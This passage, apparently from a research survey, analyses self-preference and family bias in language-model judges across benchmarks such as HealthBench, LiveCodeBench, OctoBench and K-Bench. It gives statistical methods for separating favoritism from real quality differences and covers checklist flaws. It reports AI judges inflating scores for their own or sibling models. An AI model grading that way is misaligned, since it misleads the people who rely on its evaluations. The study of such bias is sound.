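More reasoning did not remove the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% when the researchers set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. A judge can become both more accurate and more biased if it improves more at finding other models' mistakes than at finding its own.

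The bias was much weaker when judges used a checklist than when they picked the better of two answers. But it was about as strong with a checklist as with an overall score, so breaking a grade into yes-or-no items does not by itself make a judge impartial. Judging one item at a time produced slightly more bias than judging all of them together.

### Items that call for judgment

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 items written by people, some covering facts and others covering matters such as tone. A program can't check these items, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. This is a weaker standard than a unit test, and it probably hides part of the bias because every judge's family has a vote. When the researchers excluded the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's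 from 1.00 to 1.26.

They also calculated how much each judge changed the models' final scores. For each model, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove general leniency. By this measure, on a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high (interval 4.1 to 5.2), Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.5 points too high, and Gemma 3 4B 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick's difference was close to zero, and gpt-oss-120B scored itself about a point too low.

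Part of Gemma 3 4B's bonus reflects a general tendency among weaker judges to overrate weak answers, since four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated the model by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered its ratio from 1.54 to 1.38 but did not eliminate the bonus.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a positive bonus even though its ratio on HealthBench is slightly below 1. This is possible because the ratio counts only items that the model failed but the judge passed. A judge can also help its own model by wrongly failing fewer of the items the model satisfied, and some items carry more weight than others in the final score.

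The bias varied with the subject of the item. In a statistical model of the verdicts, items on communication raised the odds of an undeserved favorable verdict 6.5 times more when judges graded themselves than when they graded others. The interval runs from 1.1 to 38, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The corresponding factor was about 2 for items on emergency referrals and global health. Items that deduct points for a fault were also more vulnerable, but only by 8%. Whether an item tested accuracy, completeness or instruction-following made no clear difference.

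### Favoring relatives

The bias often extends to related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's overestimation rate for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, was 11.9 times its average rate for unrelated models. The same ratio was 9.0 when gpt-oss-120B judged GPT-5, higher than the 6.0 when it judged itself. The two Claude models had ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 for each other, about the same as for themselves. A rule that only stops a model from judging its own work would not prevent bias toward related models.

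Awuni and colleagues studied family preference separately from self-preference by never showing a judge its own answers. They used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared every pair of answers and chose the better one. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, which was necessary because 55% of the choices changed when the order did.

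The researchers then compared the support that different judges gave to the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, for example, while the other three judges averaged 54.4%. The difference between a family's own judge and the others was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. All four differences were statistically significant, and their average was 6.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

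To allow for differences in quality, the researchers also had people judge some of the pairs, but adjusting for their verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity seems to matter more here than it did on LiveCodeBench. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or piece of a word) in a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to one in another family's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

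The bias on a checklist benchmark is probably smaller than 6.7 points, because the judges in this study chose between two answers, the format in which Pombal and colleagues found the strongest bias. The four model families are also several generations old.

### What is known about agents' runs

In IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, the judge reads a single answer. In an agent benchmark, it reads a long record of actions. Many of these show little of the model's style, because a command such as `pip install` looks the same whichever model runs it. This might weaken self-preference, but the length of the record might strengthen it, and so far there is little evidence either way.

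Pisupati and colleagues made the most direct comparison. One agent built on GPT-OSS-20B and another on Qwen3-235B handled customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and the Qwen agent also did data analysis tasks. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B judged every step. A judge that favors its own model family should flag fewer errors in that family's runs, but neither judge did so to a statistically significant degree.

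This is evidence against a large effect, but the test compares how often judges flagged errors, not how often the judges were wrong. The two agents were also not equally good, and the judges found more errors in GPT-OSS-20B's customer-service runs than in Qwen's. A GPT judge could therefore have been lenient toward GPT-OSS-20B and still flagged errors in its runs more often than in Qwen's.

The human checks allow a rough correction. In the customer-service runs, GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort raised 23 false alarms (flags that people rejected) about its relative and 38 about Qwen, which would fit a family preference. At low effort, the counts were almost equal, at 89 and 91. Qwen3 raised 10 false alarms about its own runs and 12 about its rival's. Only the first difference is noticeable, and it could easily be chance. People checked only the errors that judges had flagged, so these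 counts cannot show whether a judge overlooked more of its own model's mistakes, which is the form of bias that Pombal and colleagues measured.

Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that one of their results is consistent with self-preference. They told judges, falsely, that an expert had already reviewed a run and reached the opposite conclusion, then measured how often the judges abandoned a correct verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs in two of the five datasets, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. As a judge on those datasets, it abandoned only 3% and 18% of its correct verdicts, compared with 37% and 39% for Claude Opus 4.7.

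Their counts do not support that reading very well. Sonnet also gave up fewer correct verdicts than Opus on the other three datasets. On SWE-bench Verified, it corrected only 8 of 107 wrong verdicts even when the note was right. This looks more like a general tendency to keep its verdicts than favoritism. Without any note, it judged 79% of its own SWE-bench runs correctly, the same as Opus and close to Qwen3-235B's 78%.

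Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives slightly more reason for suspicion. Without a note, the two Claude judges graded 67% and 63% of Sonnet's runs correctly, while Qwen3-235B graded 76% correctly and GPT-OSS-120B 83%. But the Claude judges were the more accurate pair on the three datasets that Sonnet had not produced. This pattern would be expected if they were too generous to Claude's work, but accuracy figures do not show whether their extra mistakes favored the agent. The dataset also has only 112 runs, and Brown and colleagues did not design the experiment to test for such favoritism.

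### A benchmark whose judges also compete

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in *CAREBench*, a benchmark whose three judges are also on its leaderboard. It tests how chat models respond to 500 prompts that involve a risk to children, such as a request for help in gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each response from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or higher counts as a failure. The researchers gave Opus 70% of the weight because that weighting matched human labels best.

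They first recalculated every model's failure rate with each judge alone and with the judges weighted equally. They found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family, and the comparison between models stayed much the same. The main exception was when Gemini was the only judge, and Gemini was also the judge that agreed least with people.

A more sensitive analysis did find a bias. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,489 individual verdicts, accounting for each judge's strictness and each tested model's quality. The odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were 0.70 times as high when the response came from the judge's own model family. For example, a response that other judges would reject 30% of the time would be rejected about 23% of the time by a judge from its own family. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 2 × 10⁻⁹).

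The two findings are compatible. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, so a bias of a few points would be hard to see and too small to reverse the overall ranking. It could still affect the order of models with similar failure rates, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (31.9%), Grok 4.1 (33.1%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (33.6%). Of these three, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is related to one of the judges, and the effect was probably small because the Gemini judge's verdicts have only 5% of the weight.

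### When only the checklist author is separate

OctoBench does not test GPT-5.1, which wrote its checklists, but two of its three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, grade their own runs. Pombal and colleagues found that the same version of Sonnet did not favor itself on IFEval at its default setting, but clearly did on LiveCodeBench. Most OctoBench items are more like IFEval because they concern formats, styles and policies, although the judge has to find the evidence in a long record of code and commands.

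If Sonnet were as biased on OctoBench as on LiveCodeBench, the effect would depend on the score. Suppose that two models each satisfy 97% of the items on a list of 33, and that failures are independent. Sonnet is one of them, and as a judge it wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 17% of the other model's, but never fails an item that a model satisfied. The share of items passed (CSR) is then:

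$$\text{CSR}_{\text{own}} = 0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.30 = 97.9\%$$

$$\text{CSR}_{\text{other}} = 0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.17 = 97.5\%$$

The share of tasks with a perfect result (ISR) is:

$$\text{ISR}_{\text{own}} = 0.979^{33} = 49.6\%$$

$$\text{ISR}_{\text{other}} = 0.9751^{33} = 43.5\%$$

A gap of 0.4 points in CSR becomes a gap of 6 points in ISR, because many runs fail only one item and a single generous verdict makes them perfect. If the other two judges treat both models alike, averaging the three reduces the gap to about 2 points. Failures on OctoBench cluster in certain tasks, so the real effect is probably smaller.

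A bias of two percentage points could change the order in the middle of OctoBench's ISR ranking. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro share third place at 14.7%, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking at 13.0% and ChatGLM-4.6 at 12.7%. Both third-place models are also judges of their own outputs, while no judge is from the same family as either of the next two. Ding and colleagues report no sign of self-preference, and the order may well be right, but the gap between the two pairs is no larger than the bias in this example.

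A judge may also help decide which conditional items apply to a run. It could then favor its own model by treating an item the model failed as irrelevant, which removes that item from the score. None of these studies measured this kind of leniency, because their items applied to every answer or came with a fixed list.

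## Telling favoritism from real differences in quality

One objection to findings of self-preference is that a strong judge may rate its own work highly because the work is good.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on mathematics problems, factual questions and short programming tasks, all of which have answers that a program can check. Each of eleven judge models compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and either chose the answer it judged better or declared a tie.

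The results largely support the objection. Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, and the strongest models were usually right to do so. In the mathematics comparisons where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

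Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 comparisons. If it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 96% of its picks for itself are justified, yet it picks itself in 80% of the cases where it is wrong.

Even the 86% figure does not prove favoritism, because a model that gives a wrong answer may rate that answer just as highly when another model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, then having the judge compare it with the same better answer. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

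The control can change whether a model appears to favor its own answers. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 43.5%, 22.9 points higher than for other models' inferior answers. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 33.5%, but this was 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, only 51% of the results remained statistically significant.

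Even with this control, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer only because it repeats the misreading behind it.

### What a test has to subtract

Both studies depended on knowing which answer was better. Many agent benchmarks with model judges have no answer key, so researchers have to use other judges' scores to estimate the score a model should have received.

A judge's mark for its own model depends on the quality of the work, the judge's general strictness, and any favoritism. Suppose a judge gives its own model's work 8 out of 10 and other models' work an average of 6. Its strictness can't explain this gap, because it applies to all the marks, but the model's work may really be two points better. *Play Favorites*, a 2025 paper on measuring this bias, warns that earlier studies risk confusing bias with such real differences in performance. Comparing the judge's mark with other judges'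 marks for the same work removes the effect of quality, but it makes a judge that is lenient with everyone look biased, so a fair test needs both comparisons.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. The researchers ran the benchmark in August 2026, using 178 requests from users of K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent for scientists. Nine models attempted each request once in the same scaffold. Three judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max) then each gave every run an overall score from 0 to 10. Sol and Grok were also among the nine models. The researchers removed model names from everything the judges saw, but this does not hide a model's writing style.

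To see how their measure works, suppose that the score judge *a* gives model *b* is a sum of three parts:

$$s_{a \to b} = q_b + t_a + f_{a \to b}$$

Here *q<sub>b</sub>* is the quality of the model's work, *t<sub>a</sub>* is the judge's general leniency, and *f* is favoritism, which is zero if the judge treats the model like any other. Now take a judge *j* that is also a tested model. The gap between its score for itself and its average score for the other models is:

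$$\bar{s}_{j \to j} - \bar{s}_{j \to \text{others}} = q_j - q_{\text{others}} + f_{j \to j}$$

The judge's leniency has canceled out because it is part of both scores. The other judges, or peers, have no reason to favor model *j*, so the same gap in their scores contains only the difference in quality:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{peers} \to j} - \bar{s}_{\text{peers} \to \text{others}} = q_j - q_{\text{others}}$$

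Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves the favoritism, which Brueckner and colleagues call calibration-adjusted self-preference (SP):

$$\text{SP}_j = \left(\bar{s}_{j \to j} - \bar{s}_{j \to \text{others}}\right) - \left(\bar{s}_{\text{peers} \to j} - \bar{s}_{\text{peers} \to \text{others}}\right)$$

Unlike the ratio that Pombal and colleagues used, this measure does not require anyone to know which verdicts were wrong. For the two judges that were also contestants, it gives:

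$$\text{SP}_{\text{Sol}} = (7.90 - 5.06) - (8.10 - 6.09) = 2.84 - 2.01 = +0.83$$

$$\text{SP}_{\text{Grok}} = (7.26 - 6.11) - (6.80 - 5.76) = 1.15 - 1.04 = +0.11$$

Sol's bias toward its own runs appears only when its marks for them are compared with its marks for the other models. It gave its own runs 7.90, slightly less than the 8.10 they got from its peers, but its marks for the other models averaged one point below its peers' marks.

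Sol's 0.83-point bonus for itself is about twice the 0.42-point lead that put it ahead of second-placed Claude Opus 5 on the leaderboard. But Sol was only one of three judges, so a bonus of that size raises its published average by just 0.28. Sol's low mark for Opus 5 affected the order more: 6.40, compared with 8.15 from Grok and 8.29 from Qwen. Grok and Qwen both ranked Opus 5 first, by 0.14 and 0.09 points respectively. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat first place as unresolved.

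### When strictness is not constant

The formula assumes that a strict judge marks every model down by the same amount. Sol did not.

| Model judged | Sol's score | Difference from the other two judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | −1.82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.80 | −1.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | −1.53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | −1.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3.76 | −0.77 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.42 | −0.55 |
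| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | −0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.61 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | −0.21 |

The weakest models have few points to lose, so a strict judge can't mark them down very far. Including them in the baseline makes Sol look less strict than it was with good work, which understates its self-preference. The four stronger models from other developers lost an average of 1.53 points. Against that baseline, Sol's own bonus is 1.32 points. The bonus for GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, is 1.10 points, the figure Brueckner and colleagues report.

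Sol's scores could also reflect a stricter standard on overclaiming, where a model overstates the quality or certainty of its work, rather than favoritism. The judges noted overclaiming in 6% of their assessments of Sol and 10% of those of Luna, but in at least 27% for each of the other seven models. If Sol penalizes overclaiming more heavily than the other judges do, it will mark down those seven models more than the two from OpenAI. However, Sol also helped decide which runs had overclaimed, so any favoritism could have affected these percentages too.

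Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a real disagreement about quality from a preference for related models. They give no interval for either SP value, and no person scored any of the runs. The SP of 0.83 shows that Sol scored its own runs unusually favorably compared with the other judges, but not which judges were right.

### OctoBench's scores, judge by judge

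Ding and colleagues do not calculate such a measure for OctoBench, but they publish each judge's scores, so we can apply the K-Bench formula to them. The table shows the share of tasks that each of the three judges scored as perfect (ISR).

| Tested model | GPT-5.1 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.21% | 31.26% | 25.86% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 19.68% | 18.01% | 16.75% |
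| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.30% | 14.69% | 14.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.11% | 12.97% | 15.88% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 15.10% | 12.34% | 10.74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12.85% | 12.76% | 13.25% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 12.12% | 8.83% | 8.04% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 10.02% | 9.62% | 9.78% |

Sonnet gave itself 12.97% and the other seven models an average of 15.36%. The other two judges gave Sonnet an average of 15.50% and the same seven models 15.05%. The calculation for Gemini works the same way:

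$$\text{SP}_{\text{Sonnet}} = (12.97 - 15.36) - (15.50 - 15.05) \approx -2.8$$

$$\text{SP}_{\text{Gemini}} = (14.06 - 14.33) - (15.00 - 15.56) \approx +0.3$$

Sonnet therefore scored itself about 2.8 points lower than the other judges' marks imply, and Gemini scored itself about 0.3 points higher. Neither result suggests that the judge favored itself.

Sonnet's marks for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same developer, are another matter. To calculate a bonus for a sibling, the baseline should include only unrelated models, which here means the six that are not Claude models. Sonnet gave those six an average of 12.71%, and the other two judges gave them 13.14%:

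$$\text{Sonnet's bonus for Opus} = (31.26 - 12.71) - (26.54 - 13.14) \approx +5.2$$

With the same baseline, Sonnet's result for itself changes from −2.8 to −2.1. Sonnet had seemed harsher on itself partly because it gave Opus a high mark, which raised the average for the other models.

The bonus of 5.2 points stands out among Sonnet's verdicts. Sonnet scored the six unrelated models between about 0 and 1.3 points below the other judges' average, but it scored Opus 4.7 points above that average. However, judges can also disagree by several points about a model that is unrelated to any of them. The K-Bench formula gives a bonus of 3.5 points when Gemini judges Sonnet, which comes from a different company.

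The average share of items passed (CSR) also points the other way. By the same calculation, Sonnet gave Opus a CSR about 1.9 points lower than the other judges' marks imply. If Sonnet had overlooked more of Opus's failures in general, both scores should have been too high. Sonnet may have been generous on nearly perfect runs and stricter on the rest, but the published averages cannot show this.

These results justify a proper test but do not prove bias. They rest on only three judges, Ding and colleagues report none of them, and the published averages are not enough to calculate a meaningful confidence interval. In a better test, people would check the Opus runs that only Sonnet marked as perfect, along with similar runs by unrelated models. If Sonnet's lone passes were wrong more often for Opus than for the others, that would be much stronger evidence of favoritism.

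### Why stable rankings do not rule out inflation

Ding and colleagues conclude from the rankings that OctoBench's judges show no self-preference. No model's rank changed by more than one place between judges. Sonnet ranked itself fourth, and Gemini ranked Sonnet third and itself fourth.

This check cannot detect a judge inflating the score of a model that already leads. Opus leads the second-placed model by 7.5 points with GPT-5.1 as judge, 9.1 with Gemini and 13.3 with Sonnet. It would rank first with all three judges whether Sonnet had added 20 points to its score or none. Checking where judges rank themselves also does not show how they treat sibling models.

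K-Bench confirms that judges can rank models similarly and still treat them unequally. Its three judges ranked the nine models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.955, where 1 means complete agreement. Yet Sol's self-preference of 0.83 points appears in the same scores.

On OctoBench, any inflation of Opus's score was too small to affect first place. Without Sonnet's verdicts, Opus's ISR falls from 28.1% to 26.5%, still well ahead of MiniMax-M2.1 at 18.2%. Sonnet's ISR rises from 14.7% to 15.5%, which breaks its tie with Gemini 3 Pro for third place. There is no sign in these scores that self-preference lifted Sonnet past Kimi K2 Thinking in the middle of the ranking, though it could have.

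### When difficulty looks like bias

Another kind of test compares how a judge performs on its own model's runs and on other models' runs. The result can be misleading if some runs are harder to judge than others.

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, September 2026) tested 25 judges on 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations. In each pair, the same model handled the same task twice, with instructions to do better in one run on a quality such as friendliness. Each judge scored the two runs separately, and its scores counted as correct if the better run got the higher one. Three of the judges had also produced the conversations.

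| Judge | Accuracy on its own runs | Accuracy on other runs | Gap | Gap for all 25 judges on the same runs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 | +7.2 | +1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Nemotron Lightning 3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 | −7.6 | −8.1 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the gaps mostly follow differences in how hard each model's runs are to judge. The 25 judges together were more accurate on gpt-oss-120b's runs (74.9%) than on gpt-oss-20b's (70.5%) or Nemotron's (65.1%). Without the table's last two columns, gpt-oss-120b would seem to have a special understanding of its own work, and Nemotron would seem unable to judge its own. Subtracting the gap for all 25 judges, as in the table, removes most of gpt-oss-120b's gap and about half of Nemotron's.

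Even the remaining 8 points for Nemotron probably have little to do with judging its own work. Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which have roughly similar overall accuracy, did about 18 and 19 points worse on Nemotron's runs than on the others. Less accurate judges seem to have had particular trouble with these conversations, regardless of which company made the judge.

The test would also miss the most obvious form of favoritism, a fixed bonus that a judge adds to every run by its own model. Both runs in a pair come from the same model, so the judge would usually still put them in the right order. Its accuracy would not change, but its own model would gain the full bonus on a leaderboard.

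### A large data set with no clear own-model premium

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for favoritism in an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models had written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Each model then judged the descriptions by all five models, including its own, by choosing between each one and a human-written description of the same item. This gives 25 results for each type of item, one for each pairing of judge and writer.

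Żatuchin's analysis, from October 2026, splits each result into parts, much as the K-Bench formula does. If *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of choices in which model *j* preferred model *i*'s text to the human one, then:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

In this formula, *μ* is the overall average, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how much the judges overall like model *i*'s writing, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how much judge *j* likes model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the extra preference for a model's own text. *e<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever the other terms do not explain. In a complete table, *γ* is the average of the five own-model results minus the average of the other twenty, because every writer and every judge appears equally often within each group.

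Some difference between the two averages will arise by chance. To find out how large a chance difference could be, Żatuchin used a permutation test. Five judges can be paired one-to-one with five writers in 120 ways, and only the true pairing gives every judge its own texts. Żatuchin calculated *γ* for all 120 pairings, treating each as if it were the true one. If models favor their own texts, the true pairing should give one of the highest values.

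| Type of text | Own-model premium | 95% interval | Share of matchings with at least as large a premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 24% |
| Scientific papers | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 74% |
| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 7% |
| All three combined | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 14% |

The combined premium of 0.019 means models chose their own texts about two percentage points more often than the other factors predict. Seventeen of the 120 matchings produced a premium at least as large, so this could easily be chance. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, which makes a large effect unlikely, but it could have missed a premium of two or three points.

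The order of the options could also have created a false result. Llama 3.1 70B's choices depended only on the order for 72% of its own product descriptions, compared with 26% of other models' descriptions. This made it look about 20 points harder on its own texts. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favored its own texts by only two points.

### Why more models help more than more trials

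A natural response to an uncertain result is to collect more verdicts, but this helps less than it seems. Some of the noise belongs to particular pairs of models. One judge may happen to like another's film summaries, for example, and this quirk will remain however many summaries it reads. For a study with *k* models and *n* choices per pair, the standard error of the premium is:

$$\text{SE}(\gamma) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

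Here *p* is the typical share of choices that go to the model's text, and *σ* is the size of the pair-specific noise. Adding models shrinks the whole expression, while collecting more choices shrinks only the second term in the numerator.

The table uses Żatuchin's estimates of *σ* = 0.037 and *p* = 0.7. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true premium of five points.

| Models | Choices per pair | Total choices | Chance of detection |
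|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Going from five models to eight is therefore about as useful as collecting 15 times as many choices with the original five, and it takes about a sixth as many choices in total. Ignoring the pair-specific noise can also make researchers too confident in a result. When Żatuchin analyzed individual choices without accounting for this noise, the same small premium appeared highly significant.

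OctoBench's results do not firmly show whether judges favor themselves, mainly because only two of its tested models judged their own work. Running more tasks would measure those two judges more precisely but would not show whether judges in general do.

### What the null result covers

The five models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between short texts, which is quite different from checking an agent's run against a list. The data include only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about family preference. Żatuchin, who owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses a business interest in the question.

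Other experiments had different results. Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The own-model premium was 0.148, the largest among the 24 possible matchings. But a passage that a model writes about a question usually contains the answer the model would have given without it, so the models may have favored their own passages for their content rather than their style. Żatuchin also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's.

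The strongest pattern in the Laurito data was common to all five models. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55 to 76% for the models and 29% for people.

The K-Bench formula cannot detect a taste that all the judges share, because it measures quality by the other judges' marks. If every judge likes a certain style, a model that writes in that style gains points from all of them, and the formula includes those points in its measure of quality. Adding judges from more companies would not reveal the problem if they have the same taste. Researchers would need a standard from outside the panel, such as human verdicts or a program that checks the result.

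## What a checklist inherits from a reference agent that is not tested

OctoBench and GISAgentBench leave the reference agent out of the test so that its own work cannot raise its score. But its choices, omissions and mistakes can remain in the checklist or answer key, where they help tested models that work in a similar way.

Suppose that a share *h* of the items reward the reference agent's way of working instead of anything the task requires, and that all models pass the other items equally often. If models A and B work in that way with probabilities *q<sub>A</sub>* and *q<sub>B</sub>*, the gap in the average share of items passed (CSR) is:

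$$\text{CSR}_A - \text{CSR}_B = h\,(q_A - q_B)$$

If *h* is 10% and the two probabilities are 90% and 60%, model A gains three points on model B. The reference agent's probability would be close to 100%, so leaving it out excludes the model likely to gain most, but the gap between A and B remains. On OctoBench, 1.35 points of CSR separate third place from eighth, so an *h* of 5% could be enough to change the order.

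### When another route is also right

In the `parse_duration` task, the user asks for an error on negative durations but does not say which kind. Suppose the reference agent raises a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unacceptable value, and the checklist author writes the item "Does `parse_duration` raise a `ValueError` for negative durations?" An agent that defines a new error type for the library fails this item even though it did what the user asked.

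Builders usually rely on human reviewers to remove such items. Reviewers catch many faults, as the GIS experts did on GISAgentBench, but omissions are harder to spot. In DynamicMCPBench, the benchmark for agents that use online tools, a requirement can list several interchangeable tools, any of which satisfies it. When Kamiński and colleagues audited 100 tasks, all 67 listed alternatives were equivalent. They did not measure how many equivalent tools the lists had left out.

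Missing alternatives may partly explain why human reviewers would have passed about half of the attempts the program failed. The same reviewers agreed with 95% of its passes, so most of its errors lowered the tested agent's score.

Even extensive review can miss an arbitrary choice. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides a step-by-step plan for each of 101 tasks that involve online tools. Experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans, and the team checked every task in at least three runs. One task asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the published plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that searches for the phrase in the request will probably find different videos, so its spreadsheet will not match the reference. The published plan may differ from the one used in the test, but this kind of mistake is easy to miss because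 the plan runs without errors and produces a plausible table.

### When a requirement never comes up

Suppose the library's `docs` folder has its own policy file, which the scaffold loads only when an agent opens that folder. The file requires a dated entry for every change to the documentation. The reference agent never opens the folder, so the rule doesn't appear in its trajectory and the checklist has no item about it. A tested agent that updates the documentation therefore gets the same score whether or not it adds the entry.

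The standard reply is to run the reference agent many times. If the agent opens the folder in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that at least one of *n* runs records the rule is:

$$P(\text{rule recorded}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 16 runs, the number used for OctoBench, this chance is 81% if *p* is 10%, but only 15% if *p* is 1%. If the agent never opens the folder, no number of runs will record the rule. Adding runs by a second model would help more than adding runs by the first. Suppose the first model opens the folder in 1% of its runs and the second in half of them. Eight runs by each would have a more than 99% chance of recording the rule. The builders would have to leave the second model out of the test too, or accept that a tested model influenced the checklist. In this example, they could also give the checklist author every policy file in the repository, but that would not work for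 messages the scaffold generates during a run.

More runs also don't help if the author overlooks a requirement that it could have worked out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RubricBench* with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and other subjects. They chose pairs that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the answers. Judge models then picked the better answer in each pair with no checklist, one they had written themselves, or the experts' checklist.

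| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Experts' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The seven judges in this comparison were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the experts' checklists than with their own. GPT-5.1, which wrote OctoBench's checklists, gained 28 points.

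Zhang and colleagues also compared the experts' checklists with those generated by five methods. The generated lists covered only 26 to 54% of the experts' items, and 54 to 76% of the generated items matched nothing on the experts' lists. CheckEval, which starts from qualities that people choose, covered the most expert items.

One request was for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The experts' checklist required the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated one checked the arithmetic. Using the generated checklist, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

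OctoBench's gap is probably smaller, because the models in this study mainly missed requirements that a request implied but did not state, whereas GPT-5.1 was used on OctoBench mainly to restate written rules. An item can also be reasonable even if it matches nothing on an expert's list.

Generating more checklists for the same request barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 48.0% with four checklists to 46.8% with 32. This suggests that an author will not find a missing requirement just by rereading the same material. Running an agent more often is slightly different, since each new run can add new information to the log.

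### When a habit looks like an instruction

Suppose the reference agent ends every run with a list of the files it changed. The checklist author sees this list in all 16 trajectories and writes the item "Does the final message list every changed file?", although the instructions don't require this list. Extra runs make this problem worse, because a habit that appears 16 times looks more like a rule than one that appears once.

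A better safeguard is to tie each checklist item to the task's instruction. Qin and colleagues' Grounded Checklist Partial Credit requires every item to include a word-for-word quotation from the instruction, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. The instruction would contain nothing suitable to quote for the item about changed files.

But the program cannot check whether the item follows from the quotation. An author could quote "add a test for the new behavior" to support the item "Did the agent write the test before changing the function?", and the quotation would still match. People have to check the reasoning, and many instructions are vague enough to support more than one reading.

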